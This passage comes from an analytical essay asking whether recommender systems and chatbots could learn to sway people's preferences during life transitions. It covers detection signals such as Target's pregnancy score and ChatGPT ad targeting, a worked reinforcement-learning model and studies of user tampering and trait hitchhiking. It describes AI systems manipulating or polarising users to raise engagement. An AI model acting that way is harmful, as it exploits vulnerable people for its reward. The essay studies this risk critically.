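The newcomer may also have learned to like the gym. Franklin and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer activities they find easy, and practice makes activities easier. After a few months, the newcomer knows the machines and can lift more, while switching to another form of exercise would mean being a beginner again. This is a preference shift, and it would remain if the person moved to another town.

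A choice can last longest when it becomes part of how someone sees themselves. Mathur and colleagues theorized in 2006 that people who take on a new role look for products that help define it and discard those that belonged to the old one. A new father who buys a cargo bike may come to think of himself as someone who cycles with his children, and later choose a house and holidays to suit. The survey did not test this, since it recorded what people had changed and not how they saw themselves.

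If a company counts only sales, a customer who cannot leave is worth as much to it as one who does not want to. The difference matters to the customer because a preference, unlike a contract, has no end date.

### The change that would have happened anyway

Suppose a parent chose new over second-hand for two purchases in ten before her child was born. A year later, with a shopping feed on her phone, she chooses new for seven in ten. Safety advice, tiredness and the grandparents might have raised the number to five even without the feed. The natural shift would then be three purchases in ten, and the feed would be responsible for the other two.

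Let P₀ be her preference before the birth, P_S her later preference with the system and P_N her later preference without it. Then

P_S − P₀ = (P_N − P₀) + (P_S − P_N).

The first bracket is the natural shift and the second is the system's influence. Someone who only compared the parent before and after the birth would measure just the left-hand side, and would attribute all five purchases to the feed.

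A system can also influence someone whose preferences appear not to have changed. A man who gives up drinking after a diagnosis might lose interest in bars within a year. If his feed keeps recommending them because he used to click on them, and he still wants to go a year later, P_S equals P₀ even though the system has prevented a natural shift.

When someone's life is settled, their past choices are a fair guide to P_N. Someone who has bought the same coffee for six years would probably have bought it in the seventh. After a birth or a bereavement, past choices are much less reliable. Other people who went through the same event are an imperfect substitute, because they can change in opposite directions, as new parents did in how they travelled, and their average may then describe none of them.

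The end of the "before" period is also hard to identify. Expectant parents start to change what they want months before the birth, and the diets in Hut and Oster's data may have begun to improve before people retired or lost their jobs. A baseline taken just before the event may therefore already include part of the natural shift. Hut and Oster also warn that a household may seem to improve its diet greatly when it has only returned to normal after one bad month. To limit this error, they looked for change that lasted a year and followed a year-long baseline. The weeks around a birth or a funeral are full of unusual purchases, so a researcher who took a baseline then could easily mistake a return to normal for the influence of an AI system.

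Finally, the event changes how people use the software. A parent whose baby wakes every hour has more time to scroll at night than one whose baby sleeps, so a difference in preferences between heavy and light users may partly reflect how hard their year has been. Randomly assigning new parents to different feeds would solve this problem for the average effect, but it would not show what any one parent would otherwise have wanted. That matters when the change a parent would have gone through anyway is also used as a moral standard.

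### Whether people in transition are harder to steer

A newcomer who has no usual brand has to look at the options, and may read labels, ask neighbours and compare prices, while a settled shopper can buy the usual brand without looking. Similarly, the summary of Wood's experiments suggests that big changes often force people to make new choices, so they may pay more attention to new options in general. That attention doesn't benefit any particular seller. Someone who compares six bassinets may be harder to push towards the most expensive one than someone who always buys the same make.

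Durante and Laran found that people under stress may save more, or may spend more on things they see as necessities that give them some control. An anxious parent might therefore refuse a cashmere blanket but buy a breathing monitor. A seller would then do better to make a product seem necessary than to make it seem new.

The effect of stress on interest in novelty also depends on the person. Researchers at ISM, a Lithuanian business university, found that stress increased this interest among people with what psychologists call a fast life history strategy, which usually develops in an unstable, stressful childhood. Stress reduced it among people with a slow strategy. The pattern appeared with strong momentary stress but not with chronic stress, so it may not apply to a long illness or months of grief.

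Searching more does not always protect people. A newcomer who asks an assistant to compare twelve dentists considers more options than a resident who returns to the same one every year, but also lets the assistant decide which dentists to list first and what to mention about each. If the comparison is biased, the extra searching could make the newcomer easier to influence.

Researchers could test the premise directly by repeating the Peterborough design but giving people a few months' free supply of an unfamiliar brand instead of the advice. They would then end the offer, make sure that the old and new brands were equally easy to buy, and record everyone's purchases for several years. If the free supply had a larger lasting effect on recent movers than on settled residents, the transition would have made it easier to create a lasting preference.

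None of the studies of life events, storms or migrants combined these elements. They give reason to believe that upheaval encourages people to try new things, and that brand preferences formed over years of buying can last for decades. They do not show whether a few months of influence after a transition could create a preference that lasts, or whether most people would return to their old brand, as the water buyers did.

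## How a system can tell that someone is in transition

A system can time its influence to a life transition only if its data changes when the transition happens, and usually much of it does. People who have a child, move house or fall ill change what they buy and search for, where they go and when they sleep. Many also describe the event to a chatbot. Advertisers have used most of these signals for years, so the claim that software can detect transitions is fairly well supported, but nearly all of the evidence concerns companies that set out to find such people.

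### Target's pregnancy score

The best-known case is a pregnancy score at the American retailer Target, which Charles Duhigg described in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012), an article for The New York Times Magazine. Birth records in the United States are usually public, so companies send parents many offers as soon as a child is born. Target's marketers wanted to reach parents earlier, in the second trimester, so they asked Andrew Pole, a statistician at the company, to identify pregnant customers who had not told Target.

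Pole began with women Target already knew were pregnant because they had joined its baby-shower registry. Many bought supplements such as calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks, and larger amounts of unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester. Pole identified about 25 products that, analysed together, let him give each shopper a pregnancy score and estimate her due date, so Target could match its coupons to the stage of pregnancy. An unnamed executive told Duhigg that after some women reacted badly, Target began printing baby coupons beside ones for lawnmowers and wine glasses to make the selection look random.

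Some of this is better supported than the rest. Pole explained the method on the record until Target told him to stop. Target said Duhigg's account contained inaccurate information but would not identify it. Duhigg gives no error rate for the score. The often-quoted 87% chance of pregnancy comes from a Target employee's hypothetical example of a shopper who bought cocoa-butter lotion, a large handbag, supplements and a blue rug.

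Most people remember the anecdote about a man near Minneapolis who complained to a Target manager that his daughter, still at school, was receiving coupons for cribs and baby clothes. A few days later he apologised, having learned that she was pregnant. Duhigg heard this from an employee who took part in the conversation, and names neither the father nor the daughter. Even if it happened as told, it is weak evidence that the score worked. A large retailer sends baby coupons to many households, and some will include a pregnant teenager by chance.

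Target's staff chose to predict pregnancy, built the score and decided how to use it. The case shows that shopping baskets contain information about pregnancy, but not that a system trained only to raise sales would learn to single out pregnant customers. No other example of targeting that people designed shows that either.

### Searches, places and apps

A person's searches can reveal a transition before any purchase does, and so can the posts they pause on. *A new mom's experience falling down the algorithm rabbit hole*, from You Can Know Things, is a first-person account by a physician-scientist who spent half a PhD studying breast milk and writes about the dangers of unvetted health information online. As a new mother, she still found that her feed inferred her questions and supplied answers, accurate or not. She suspects the same happens to people newly diagnosed with cancer. This is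 one person's impression, and she could not see what the software had recorded about her.

Location data can reveal events that people tell nobody about. In 2024, Techdirt's *Wyden* reported a US senator's finding that a data broker's records of visits to abortion clinics had helped others target the visitors with misinformation. Location data shows less sensitive transitions just as clearly. For example, if someone's phone starts to be at a new address every night, they have probably moved house.

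Some parents record the signals themselves. They log things like feeds and naps in baby-tracking apps, which creates a record of the household's disrupted nights. Pybus, Matheson and Lachmansingh (2026) audited such apps in *Extraction-by-design* and found profiling, cross-border data transfers and failures to comply with policy.

### One volunteer's change of routine

A change of routine may be detectable even when no single search or purchase reveals the transition. *NextMe-800* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed one volunteer who wore camera glasses for nearly 800 hours over 126 days. AI models turned the video into written descriptions of the volunteer's activities, which the researchers used to trace 34 everyday behaviours. Fourteen stayed stable, while the others appeared, faded, lapsed and resumed, or belonged to only one phase of the four months.

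The analysis detected 27 dates on which a behaviour changed. Sixteen were within seven days of one of two life transitions, the end of the volunteer's exams and a move for an internship. If the 27 changes had been spread evenly over the 126 days, only about six would have fallen within those two windows, which cover at most 30 days.

A phone could have detected several of these changes without a camera. Gym visits went from almost none to about one every other day after mid-July. Lunches with colleagues began on the day of the move. The volunteer, who had practised the guitar in only one place, stopped practising after the move.

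Data from one participant can show that transitions leave such traces, but not how common or clear those traces are in other people. The participant was a student, and neither transition resembles a birth or a bereavement. The 16 changes are also not independent, since a new workplace can bring a new lunch, commute and gym at once. The researchers knew when the transitions had happened, but a detector would have to infer this from the changes, and 11 of the 27 changes came at other times.

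The record also has gaps. Meng and colleagues count 18 days without any recording, which would leave 108 recorded days, but their chart of habits covers 114. Even on a recorded day, a behaviour may have taken place while the camera was off.

Noticing that a routine has changed is also much easier than predicting what the person will do next. The best model scored 0.38 on prediction, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. In a small test on 24 moments, the volunteer scored about the same as the strongest models.

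To time its influence, a system may only need to notice that someone's routines have changed, since Friman and colleagues linked looser habits to disrupted routines rather than to life events themselves. A system that tracked only routines would miss a birth that barely changed the parents' routines, but it would find people whose routines had broken down for reasons that lists of life events leave out.

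### What people tell a chatbot

Users often reveal a transition in what they ask a chatbot, so it doesn't have to infer one. A parent who asks why her five-week-old wakes every forty minutes has disclosed a birth, its approximate date and her lack of sleep.

In January 2026, *Beyond Judgment* (Sharmin and Ratna, 2026) surveyed 107 mothers and pregnant women about using language models for reassurance and support. About four in five used them during night-time caregiving, most of them only for quick information, but about a fifth of the whole sample turned to a model at least occasionally because they felt alone. Nearly a quarter had sought reassurance when they felt guilty about resting or spending too little time with their child.

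Four in five also said that they at least occasionally preferred a language model because it answered without judgment or criticism. One mother often asked ChatGPT how to help her underweight daughter gain weight, because people blamed her for the girl's poor appetite whenever she raised the subject. If her experience is typical, mothers may tell a chatbot about some difficulties that they keep from their own families, which gives it a kind of information that no shop has had.

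The sample limits what these figures can show. Sharmin and Ratna recruited through Facebook groups and asked participants to share the link, which favours women who are comfortable with such tools. Only 27 participants had a youngest child who was unborn or under one, so most were no longer in the first months after a birth. More than half said they still missed human warmth. Sharmin and Ratna asked about use and feelings, but did not test whether the tools' answers changed what anyone wanted.

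Software can also sort such disclosures in bulk, as the study of Claude conversations did when it rated how vulnerable users were.

### Audiences for sale

Advertisers rarely have to work out for themselves who is in transition. Google has for years let them target people by life event, such as moving house, getting married or graduating. Meta has offered categories that include new parents and people who have recently moved. The advertiser chooses the event, and the platform's software selects the audience.

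Companies have a financial incentive to identify new parents. The American market for baby products is worth $60 billion, according to WFDD's *How new moms get sucked into mega-consumption* (2026), a public radio item on mothers who look for community online and often feel manipulated into buying. The Los Angeles Times called pregnant women a uniquely lucrative group for web platforms, because a baby brings new spending on everything from pacifiers to nursery monitors.

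Chabeli Carrazana's reporting for The 19th in September 2026 began when she and her editor realised they had faced the same flood of ads as new parents. Marketplace's item on her work describes advertisers using data to aim at expectant mothers, so the targeting starts before the birth, as it did at Target. The Longest Shortest Time puts much of the blame on brands and influencers.

The mothers Carrazana interviewed could reliably describe what they saw and bought, but they could not know why a given advertisement had reached them. The advertisement would have looked the same on their phones whether it was targeted using a purchased list, a life-event audience or a pattern the software had learned from earlier sales.

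### Advertising inside ChatGPT

An advertisement in ChatGPT can draw on what a person has just typed and on what an advertiser already knows about them. When several advertisers compete, ChatGPT first shows the ad most relevant to the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. Advertisers do not see chats, memories or personal details, and receive only totals such as the number of views and clicks.

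Advertisers can, however, upload their own lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI then matches to ChatGPT accounts. Cox (2026), a reporter at 404 Media, found this by running test advertisements in ChatGPT for *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*. Dellinger (2026) notes in *Here's How ChatGPT Is Targeting You With Ads* that advertisers may have gathered these details in any number of ways. In a newsletter, *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*, Cox called the practice normal in advertising but doubted that many users realise why they see a particular ad.

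In Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), OpenAI replies that being on a list does not by itself cause an ad to appear, that advertisers cannot see who matched, and that they can target a list only if it matches at least 25,000 users. That minimum stops anyone from singling out one person, but a large baby-goods chain could still upload its gift registry and reach 25,000 people who are all expecting a child.

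OpenAI can also receive data about what people do on other websites, because companies that advertise in ChatGPT install OpenAI's code on their own sites, as shops already do for Google and Meta. The security researcher Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, showed that this code sends OpenAI an identifier tied to the visitor's ChatGPT account, along with data on the products they search for, the articles they read and what they buy. Buchodi observed the code of 936 advertisers. OpenAI can therefore connect someone's browsing for prams with their ChatGPT account. How much this connection affects which advertisements people see is a separate question.

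The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* keeps advertisements away from some transitions. It lists "personal vulnerability" as a sensitive context, and its examples include grief, loneliness, relationship distress, housing instability and serious health conditions. The examples do not include a birth, a new job or an ordinary house move. To apply the rule, OpenAI's software has to recognise grief or serious illness in a conversation, so this safeguard also depends on detecting transitions.

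OpenAI has loosened its rules on health and finance advertising. It changed its advertising rules four times between March and August 2026, according to Southern's Search Engine Journal article *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). Since April, OpenAI no longer blocks advertisements by default when someone asks for medical, legal or financial advice. Under the August 10 version, it approves advertisers in health care, finance and legal services individually after a manual review, and may accept sellers of health insurance.

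OpenAI's help page for users still rules out ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a new diagnosis should therefore see no ads in that exchange, but might see one a minute later when comparing insurance plans.

### Why no label is needed

Nobody has to give a trained system a category called "new parent". Suppose a feed learns only to predict who will click on an advertisement for a bassinet. Let s be the signals it has about a person, such as waking hours and recent purchases, and let q(s) be the probability that someone with those signals has a newborn. If new parents click at rate a and everyone else at rate b, and the signals matter only because they indicate a newborn, then

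P(click | s) = a · q(s) + b · (1 − q(s)).

Suppose the click rate is 6% for new parents (a) and 0.5% for everyone else (b). Among people who scroll at three in the morning and have just bought unscented lotion, 40% might have a newborn, so 2.7% of the group will click. Among people with ordinary hours and purchases, perhaps 2% have a newborn, so about 0.6% will click. Training on past clicks pushes the system's predictions towards these two rates. To predict them accurately, the system has to treat the two groups differently, as it would have done with a "new parent" label.

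Deleting the label would therefore change little. If an engineer removed age, sex and family status from the data, the system could still use a person's waking hours or, without those, how quickly they order nappies. Anyone inspecting the system's code would also find no mention of babies.

This kind of learning is ordinary, and on its own it finds people who need a bassinet. To time influence to a transition, the system would also have to learn that people with these signals are easier to sway, for example that the same three-in-the-morning shoppers switch coffee brands after fewer advertisements than other people do. It could learn this in the same way if its data recorded how people responded to the advertisements.

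### Errors and privacy settings

All these signals are noisy. People with eczema also buy unscented lotion, and night-shift workers also scroll at three in the morning. Plain language is ambiguous too. Liakata, Hills and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Data Enrichment using Confidence-Aware Fine-Grained Debate among Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether language models would label the life events in 350 Reddit posts the same way experts did. Given no examples, two medium-sized models scored between 0.62 and 0.66 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many of their labels were right with how many of the events they found. Today's assistants would probably do better, because those models are now almost two years old and a single post contains far less information than months of conversation.

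Even a good detector makes many false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 shoppers are expecting a child, and that a score identifies 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It will flag 160 expectant parents and 490 other people, so about three out of four flags are wrong. A seller may not mind, because a flagged shopper is still about 12 times as likely to be expecting a child as one picked at random, and a wasted coupon costs almost nothing.

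People who are wrongly flagged may be very upset. A woman who miscarries in the fourth month has the purchase history of an expectant mother, and a retailer using a pregnancy score like Target's could keep sending her coupons timed to a birth that will not happen.

Privacy settings are a better objection, because they can remove signals altogether. The message that Buchodi intercepted included a field showing that the user had allowed analytics, so refusing consent may break the link between browsing and the ChatGPT account. But many privacy promises only restrict what advertisers can see. The company that runs the chat still receives whatever the user asks, and its ad-selection software can respond to a mention of a newborn without telling the advertiser anything.

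Noisy signals are a bigger problem for a system that protects people in transition than for one that sells to them. A filter that keeps advertisements away from grieving people fails every time it misses one, and bereavement can be harder to detect than a search for prams. A widower may mention his wife's death only in passing, while asking how to take her name off the phone contract.

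## Why training could reward waiting for a transition

An online service that can detect a birth or a house move may still gain nothing by acting on it. Whether it learns to influence people at those times depends on whether the last two premises of the argument hold, namely that its training rewards lasting preference shifts and that training finds the strategy that earns this reward. Researchers have studied both premises mainly with simulated users, whose preferences they can see directly and whose reactions they can set.

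### Four states and two actions

Developers who use reinforcement learning usually describe their problem as a Markov decision process. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out the version that suits a media feed. It has five parts:

- a set of states, which mostly record how the user responded to recent recommendations
- a set of actions, the items the system can recommend
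- a reward for each outcome
- the probability of reaching each possible next state from the current one after a given action
- a discount factor, written γ, which sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one.

Textbooks call the fourth part the transition probability. It has nothing to do with life transitions, so "movement probability" is clearer here.

In a hypothetical example, a video service has users who prefer either films or short clips and whose lives are either settled or in transition, which gives four states. Each week, the service can recommend what a user already likes, or it can push clips on someone who prefers films. All the numbers that follow are invented.

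A push costs the service 3 units of engagement, because the user watches less that week. If it succeeds, the user comes to prefer clips and watches one unit more every week for 52 weeks. The movement probability from films to clips after a push is 0.02 in settled life and 0.30 in a transition. If p is the probability of success, the service's net gain from a push is

52p − 3.

For a settled user, the expected benefit is 1.04 units, less than the 3 units lost by pushing. For a user in transition, it is 15.6 units, a net gain of 12.6. The best policy therefore recommends films to film-lovers while they are settled and pushes clips on them once their lives are disrupted.

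The result depends on several assumptions, which the table changes one at a time.

| Case | Expected benefit of a push | Worth a cost of 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Settled user | 1.04 | No |
| User in transition | 15.6 | Yes |
| User in transition, one-week horizon | 0.30 | No |
| Transition signal hidden, 5% of user-weeks in transition | 1.77 | No |
| User in transition, 20% of shifted preferences revert each week | about 1.5 | No |

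### Where the incentive appears and disappears

With a one-week horizon, the system's objective includes all the reward lost by pushing a user towards a new preference and almost none of the reward gained later. Pushing someone in transition increases total reward only if the horizon is longer than ten weeks. For a settled user, the horizon must be longer than 150 weeks, and the new preference must last that long. Waiting for a transition is therefore the best policy only for a middle range of horizons. At shorter horizons the best policy is to push nobody, and at longer ones it is to push everybody, provided their new preferences last long enough.

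Many systems use a discount factor instead of a fixed horizon. At γ = 0.9 a week, a steady stream of one unit a week is worth about 1/(1 − γ) = 10 units, the break-even point for pushing during a transition. But software may apply the discount at every recommendation rather than every week. If a user sees 100 recommendations a week, a discount factor of 0.99 per recommendation gives a horizon of only about one week, which may be too short to reward this kind of influence. A ten-week horizon would require a factor of about 0.999.

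Hiding the transition signal forces the service to treat everyone alike. The average probability of success is then 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.034, too low to justify a push. But pushing a given user becomes worthwhile once the probability that they are in transition exceeds about 13.5%. Even a crude score whose flags are wrong three times out of four would be enough. The expected benefit among the people it flagged would be 4.68, although most of them would be leading settled lives.

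Reversion shortens the benefit. If a fifth of the users who came to prefer clips go back to films each week, the new preference lasts five weeks on average, and the total benefit is 0.30 × 5 = 1.5. The push produces a net gain only if fewer than about 10% revert each week. A temporary change, like that of the shoppers who returned to their usual bottled water after a hurricane, would be useless to such a system. Some migrants kept some of their old tastes for 20 years, which suggests that other preferences could last long enough to be very useful to the system, if a push could create them.

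The least supported assumption is that a transition raises the success rate from 0.02 to 0.30. For timing to matter, the rate would have to rise to about 0.058, nearly three times the settled rate. The Peterborough experiment found only a small extra effect from reaching people after a move, and the Munich trial found none. Those trials tested advice about travel and household habits, so they don't rule out a larger difference for brands or entertainment, but they give no reason to expect a fifteenfold increase.

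The example also leaves out the natural shift. If 10% of film-lovers in transition would have come to prefer clips anyway, the push adds only 20 percentage points, and its benefit falls to 10.4. A system therefore gains less from pushing people when the disruption itself changes their tastes.

In the basic example, the service holds back from settled users only because pushing them loses money. With a cheaper push, it can do better to wait even when pushing now is profitable. Suppose the push costs 1 unit instead of 3, so that it earns 0.04 from a settled user and 14.6 from one in transition, but each user ignores every push after the first. If later gains count in full, the service does better to wait whenever the chance of a transition is above about 0.3%.

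### Incentives that a short horizon hides

In an early study, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that a short horizon can fail as a safeguard. A recommender can become more accurate by getting better at predicting what users will click, or its recommendations can make users more predictable. They call the second effect auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes.

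Such a shift can happen without anybody's preferences changing. A news site that publishes inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, leaving an audience that is more extreme on average. Similarly, if new parents who dislike bassinet advertisements stop using a feed, the ones who stay will seem to have developed a taste for bassinets. Anyone looking for timed influence would have to follow individuals, including those who leave.

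Krueger and colleagues distinguish an incentive that is present from one that is also revealed, where the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training. The video service's incentive to push is present because pushing would raise engagement over the year, but the one-week horizon is meant to keep it hidden.

To test whether it would, they had a program play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earned the program half a point more in the current round but lowered its score in the next round by a full point. Cooperating was like a push because it gave up points now for a larger gain later. Since the program learned only from its immediate reward, it should have defected every time.

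Programs trained in the ordinary way defected. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that selects among learners. They trained several copies in parallel and periodically replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Many programs then cooperated. Each still learned only from its immediate reward, but a program that had cooperated earlier was in a better position when the outer loop compared scores, so it was more likely to survive. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made cooperation more common.

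A company could add an outer loop without noticing. It might train its feed every night on that day's clicks, then every three months keep whichever version had the most active users. If one version happened to push people in transition, and those people stayed longer, the company would keep that version, even though the nightly training still had a horizon of one day.

Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without an outer loop. They used Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action in each state, and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, the program still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate in rounds right after it had cooperated, when scores were higher. This made cooperating look better than it was.

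Their simulated news recommender was closer to real products. Showing users an article raised their interest in its topic and changed how likely they were to return. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate faster and users' interests changed more. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate; less accurate ones changed users less with the outer loop than without it. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the influence on users into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that a different training method can increase it.

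They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner between separate copies of the environment so that it does not benefit later from its own actions. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the news simulation. For the video service, it would mean rotating versions of the software among groups of users so that no version kept the users it had turned into clip-lovers.

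Even a short horizon that works as intended prevents only influence that would lower the system's immediate reward. If people in transition click on clips more readily, pushing clips raises reward within the week, and a system with a one-week horizon will push them. Any lasting change in taste is then a side effect that the system has no incentive to avoid. Krueger and colleagues note more generally that removing the incentive for a behaviour does not prevent it from occurring incidentally.

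### Profile, change, satisfy

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied recommender systems that are meant to look ahead. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. The system has identical records for both students, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about national politics. An accurate model of the situation therefore needs a variable for the users' actual interests, which the system never observes and which its recommendations can change.

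Adding this variable creates a second route from recommendation to reward. On the intended route, the system recommends something the user likes and gets a click. On the second, a recommendation changes the user's interests in a way that leads to more clicks later. Kasirzadeh and Evans call using this second route user tampering, and say a system can learn to do it if changing users' interests is possible and would raise its expected reward.

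Their definition of a system that has learned to tamper compares the real training with the same training in a world where recommendations have no effect on later preferences. If the policy from the real training recommends something different in at least one state, it exploits tampering. A similar comparison would identify timed influence. Researchers would train the system in a world where life transitions do not change how easily people are influenced, then check whether it still pushes the same users at the same times.

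In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a system made 30 recommendations to a user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The simulation had five kinds of user. A strongly left-wing user, for example, clicked on left-wing articles 40% of the time and on the others 10% of the time. Kasirzadeh and Evans also built in a simplified version of a finding about polarisation, so users who saw articles from the opposing side became more likely to click on articles from their own. They capped click rates at 75%.

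The system learned a strategy with three phases. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring the user's politics. It then showed mainly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not try to change centrists, whom its recommendations could not polarise. The same phases appeared with kinds of user that were not in its training.

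A rough calculation shows how this can gain more clicks than it loses. Showing a strongly left-wing user eight right-wing articles instead of what they already like loses about 0.3 clicks per article, or 2.4 in all. If the click rate then rises from 40% to the maximum of 75%, the last 15 recommendations bring in up to 5.25 more clicks. As with the video service, the system gives up some engagement early to change the user and gains more later.

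Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a simple rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever source had done best. They find it worrying that training repeatedly produced tampering when this rule earned a similar reward. The comparison is imperfect, because about two thirds of the rule's random recommendations to a left-wing user would have come from other sources, and some of those would have polarised the user by chance.

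The experiment is better evidence that tampering earns more reward than that training would find it in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a basic form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, so the fact that it learned to tamper shows that tampering was the best policy in that environment. Companies with millions of users need versions that rely on neural networks, which are not guaranteed to find the best policy. The users were also much simpler than people, and none went through a life transition during the experiment. A realistic test of timed influence would need users whose susceptibility changed over time and a system that could detect signs of the change.

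### Which behaviours spread during training

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) studies what training does to behaviours that nobody set out to reward. It uses the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In a language model, a trait is any measurable property of its answers, such as agreeing with the user or recommending a product.

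Let s be the amount of the trait in a given answer, T its average over all answers, and ω the factor by which one training update changes that answer's probability. The change in the average is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs].

The first term, a covariance, is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely. The second term applies when the measure of the trait changes during training, as it may when the trait is measured from activity inside the model. This term is zero for visible behaviour, because the same answer to the same question always gets the same score.

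Suppose that 1% of a chat assistant's answers press a product on someone in transition, and that an update makes each of those answers 1.5 times as likely. The share rises to 1.5%, and the covariance equals the difference, 0.005. The equation holds even if these answers earned a high reward for some reason other than pressing a product. New parents might rate long, warm, personal answers highly, and those answers might also contain more recommendations. Training would then make recommendations to new parents more common even if nobody rewarded recommendations or sales. Soubki and colleagues call this effect trait hitchhiking.

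Hitchhiking can produce timed influence even if training doesn't reward lasting preference shifts and the horizon is a single conversation. But it gives a system no particular reason to prefer influence that lasts, so it is less likely to produce the specific behaviour in the argument.

Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation in a simulation with 512 questions, each with 16 possible answers. A trait that had no effect on reward became more common when it was correlated with good answers and less common when it was correlated with bad ones. It could not spread if no answer showed it. They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints from a user, some of them wrong, and rewarded only correct answers. They varied the share of correct hints from 10% to 90%, and the equation closely predicted how much the model's tendency to follow wrong hints changed. The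 result supports the method, but the model had only half a billion parameters and the task was arithmetic, so it doesn't show that assistants learn to exploit life events.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, takes up the same problem. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked it on several training set-ups and models. They want developers to be able to find and remove the pressure that produces an unwanted trait, instead of correcting the finished model. If an assistant pressed products on new parents, developers would need to establish whether the cause was the ratings, the sales data or the mix of conversations in training, since each would need a different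 fix.

Variety in the training tasks may be one pressure towards waiting for a transition. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a simple mathematical model, compares skills that work in one training environment with a general strategy that works in many. If practice in one environment also strengthens the general strategy in the others, adding environments favours that strategy, even if it is rare at first. The post's example is reasoning about how to get reward, but influencing people when their routines have broken down might be equally general. A system trained only to sell prams could do well by learning when people buy them, while one trained to sell prams, gym memberships and streaming subscriptions might do better by learning what new customers for all three have in common, perhaps a recent change in their lives. This remains a hypothesis, because the post describes several of its own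 assumptions as unrealistic, including that improving at a task does not help the general strategy.

### Short horizons, noise and rare events

These models leave out much of what makes real training difficult. Many deployed recommenders predict only the next click or purchase, and a system with a horizon that short would never push in the worked example. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that reinforcement learning is spreading among recommenders and cite Facebook as a company that has begun to use it. But reinforcement learning can have a horizon of minutes, so its use does not show that any large feed optimizes for outcomes ten weeks ahead.

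Companies can also lengthen the horizon through the reward. A service might train one program to estimate the chance that a user will still subscribe in three months, then reward its feed immediately for recommendations that raise the estimate. Even with a horizon of one step, the feed's reward would then include a forecast of the next three months. If people who have come to prefer clips are more likely to renew, the feed can be rewarded for changing their preference as soon as it does so. Goals such as retention and customer lifetime value therefore matter at least as much as the horizon in the software's settings.

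Months of noisy data are another obstacle, but the service can overcome it by pooling data across users. Suppose that users' yearly engagement varies with a standard deviation of 100 units, for reasons unrelated to the push. An average profit of 12.6 units would be impossible to see in one person's record. But if the service has 10 million film-lovers, 5% of them in transition, and tries the push on a random 1% in a given week, it will push 5,000 people in transition. The standard error of their average is 100/√5,000, or about 1.4 units, so a profit of 12.6 would stand out clearly.

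That still seems to require waiting a year for the results, by which time the company may have changed the software, the catalogue and the prices. Q-learning can avoid most of the wait. After each step, it adjusts its estimate of an action's value towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward and the second part is the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′. One week of data can show that pushes turn some film-lovers in transition into clip-lovers. Data from other users, who liked clips all along, can show how much clip-lovers watch. The system combines the two estimates without following anyone for a year.

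The shortcut works only if the state records something close to the preference, such as the share of clips in last week's viewing. It can also mislead the system, because someone the service has just pushed into watching clips may look like a long-standing clip-lover in the data but go back to films within a month. The system would then overestimate the value of the push, at least until it had enough data on people who reverted. It could therefore learn to push people in transition even when the resulting preferences don't last long enough to make the push worthwhile.

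Transitions are rare, which limits what the system can gain. If each user has one transition a year and the service pushes once, the average net gain is 12.6 units per user. For someone who otherwise provides 20 units a week, or 1,040 a year, that is an improvement of about 1.2%. Ordinary improvements in predicting what people like may add far more, and training may use its capacity on those instead. Krueger and colleagues give this as one reason why a system might not pursue an incentive even when it is revealed. However, Kasirzadeh and Evans's system learned to tamper even though tampering earned it little more than a crude policy would have. That system could train until it converged, though, and its problem had only three actions.

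Language models may need less trial and error than recommenders do to find that new parents, for example, are worth approaching. They learn from a vast amount of human writing, which includes marketing advice, psychology and stories about people who made large changes after a divorce or a diagnosis. Such a model could produce a well-timed sales pitch before anyone had rewarded it for one. In the terms of Soubki and colleagues, the trait would start above zero, so training could make it more common. But a model that has learned about a strategy may still not use it, and developers also train these models to refuse some kinds of manipulation. Measuring how often training brings out the trait requires experiments like the one in which Williams and colleagues rewarded chat models for the approval of simulated users.

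### Incentives, policies and intentions

Training can reward the video service for timing its pushes without the service learning to do so. It has learned a policy of timing them if, after training, it pushes people in transition and leaves settled people alone. It has an intention only if some part of the system represents the goal of changing people in transition while they are easy to change, and the system acts because of that goal.

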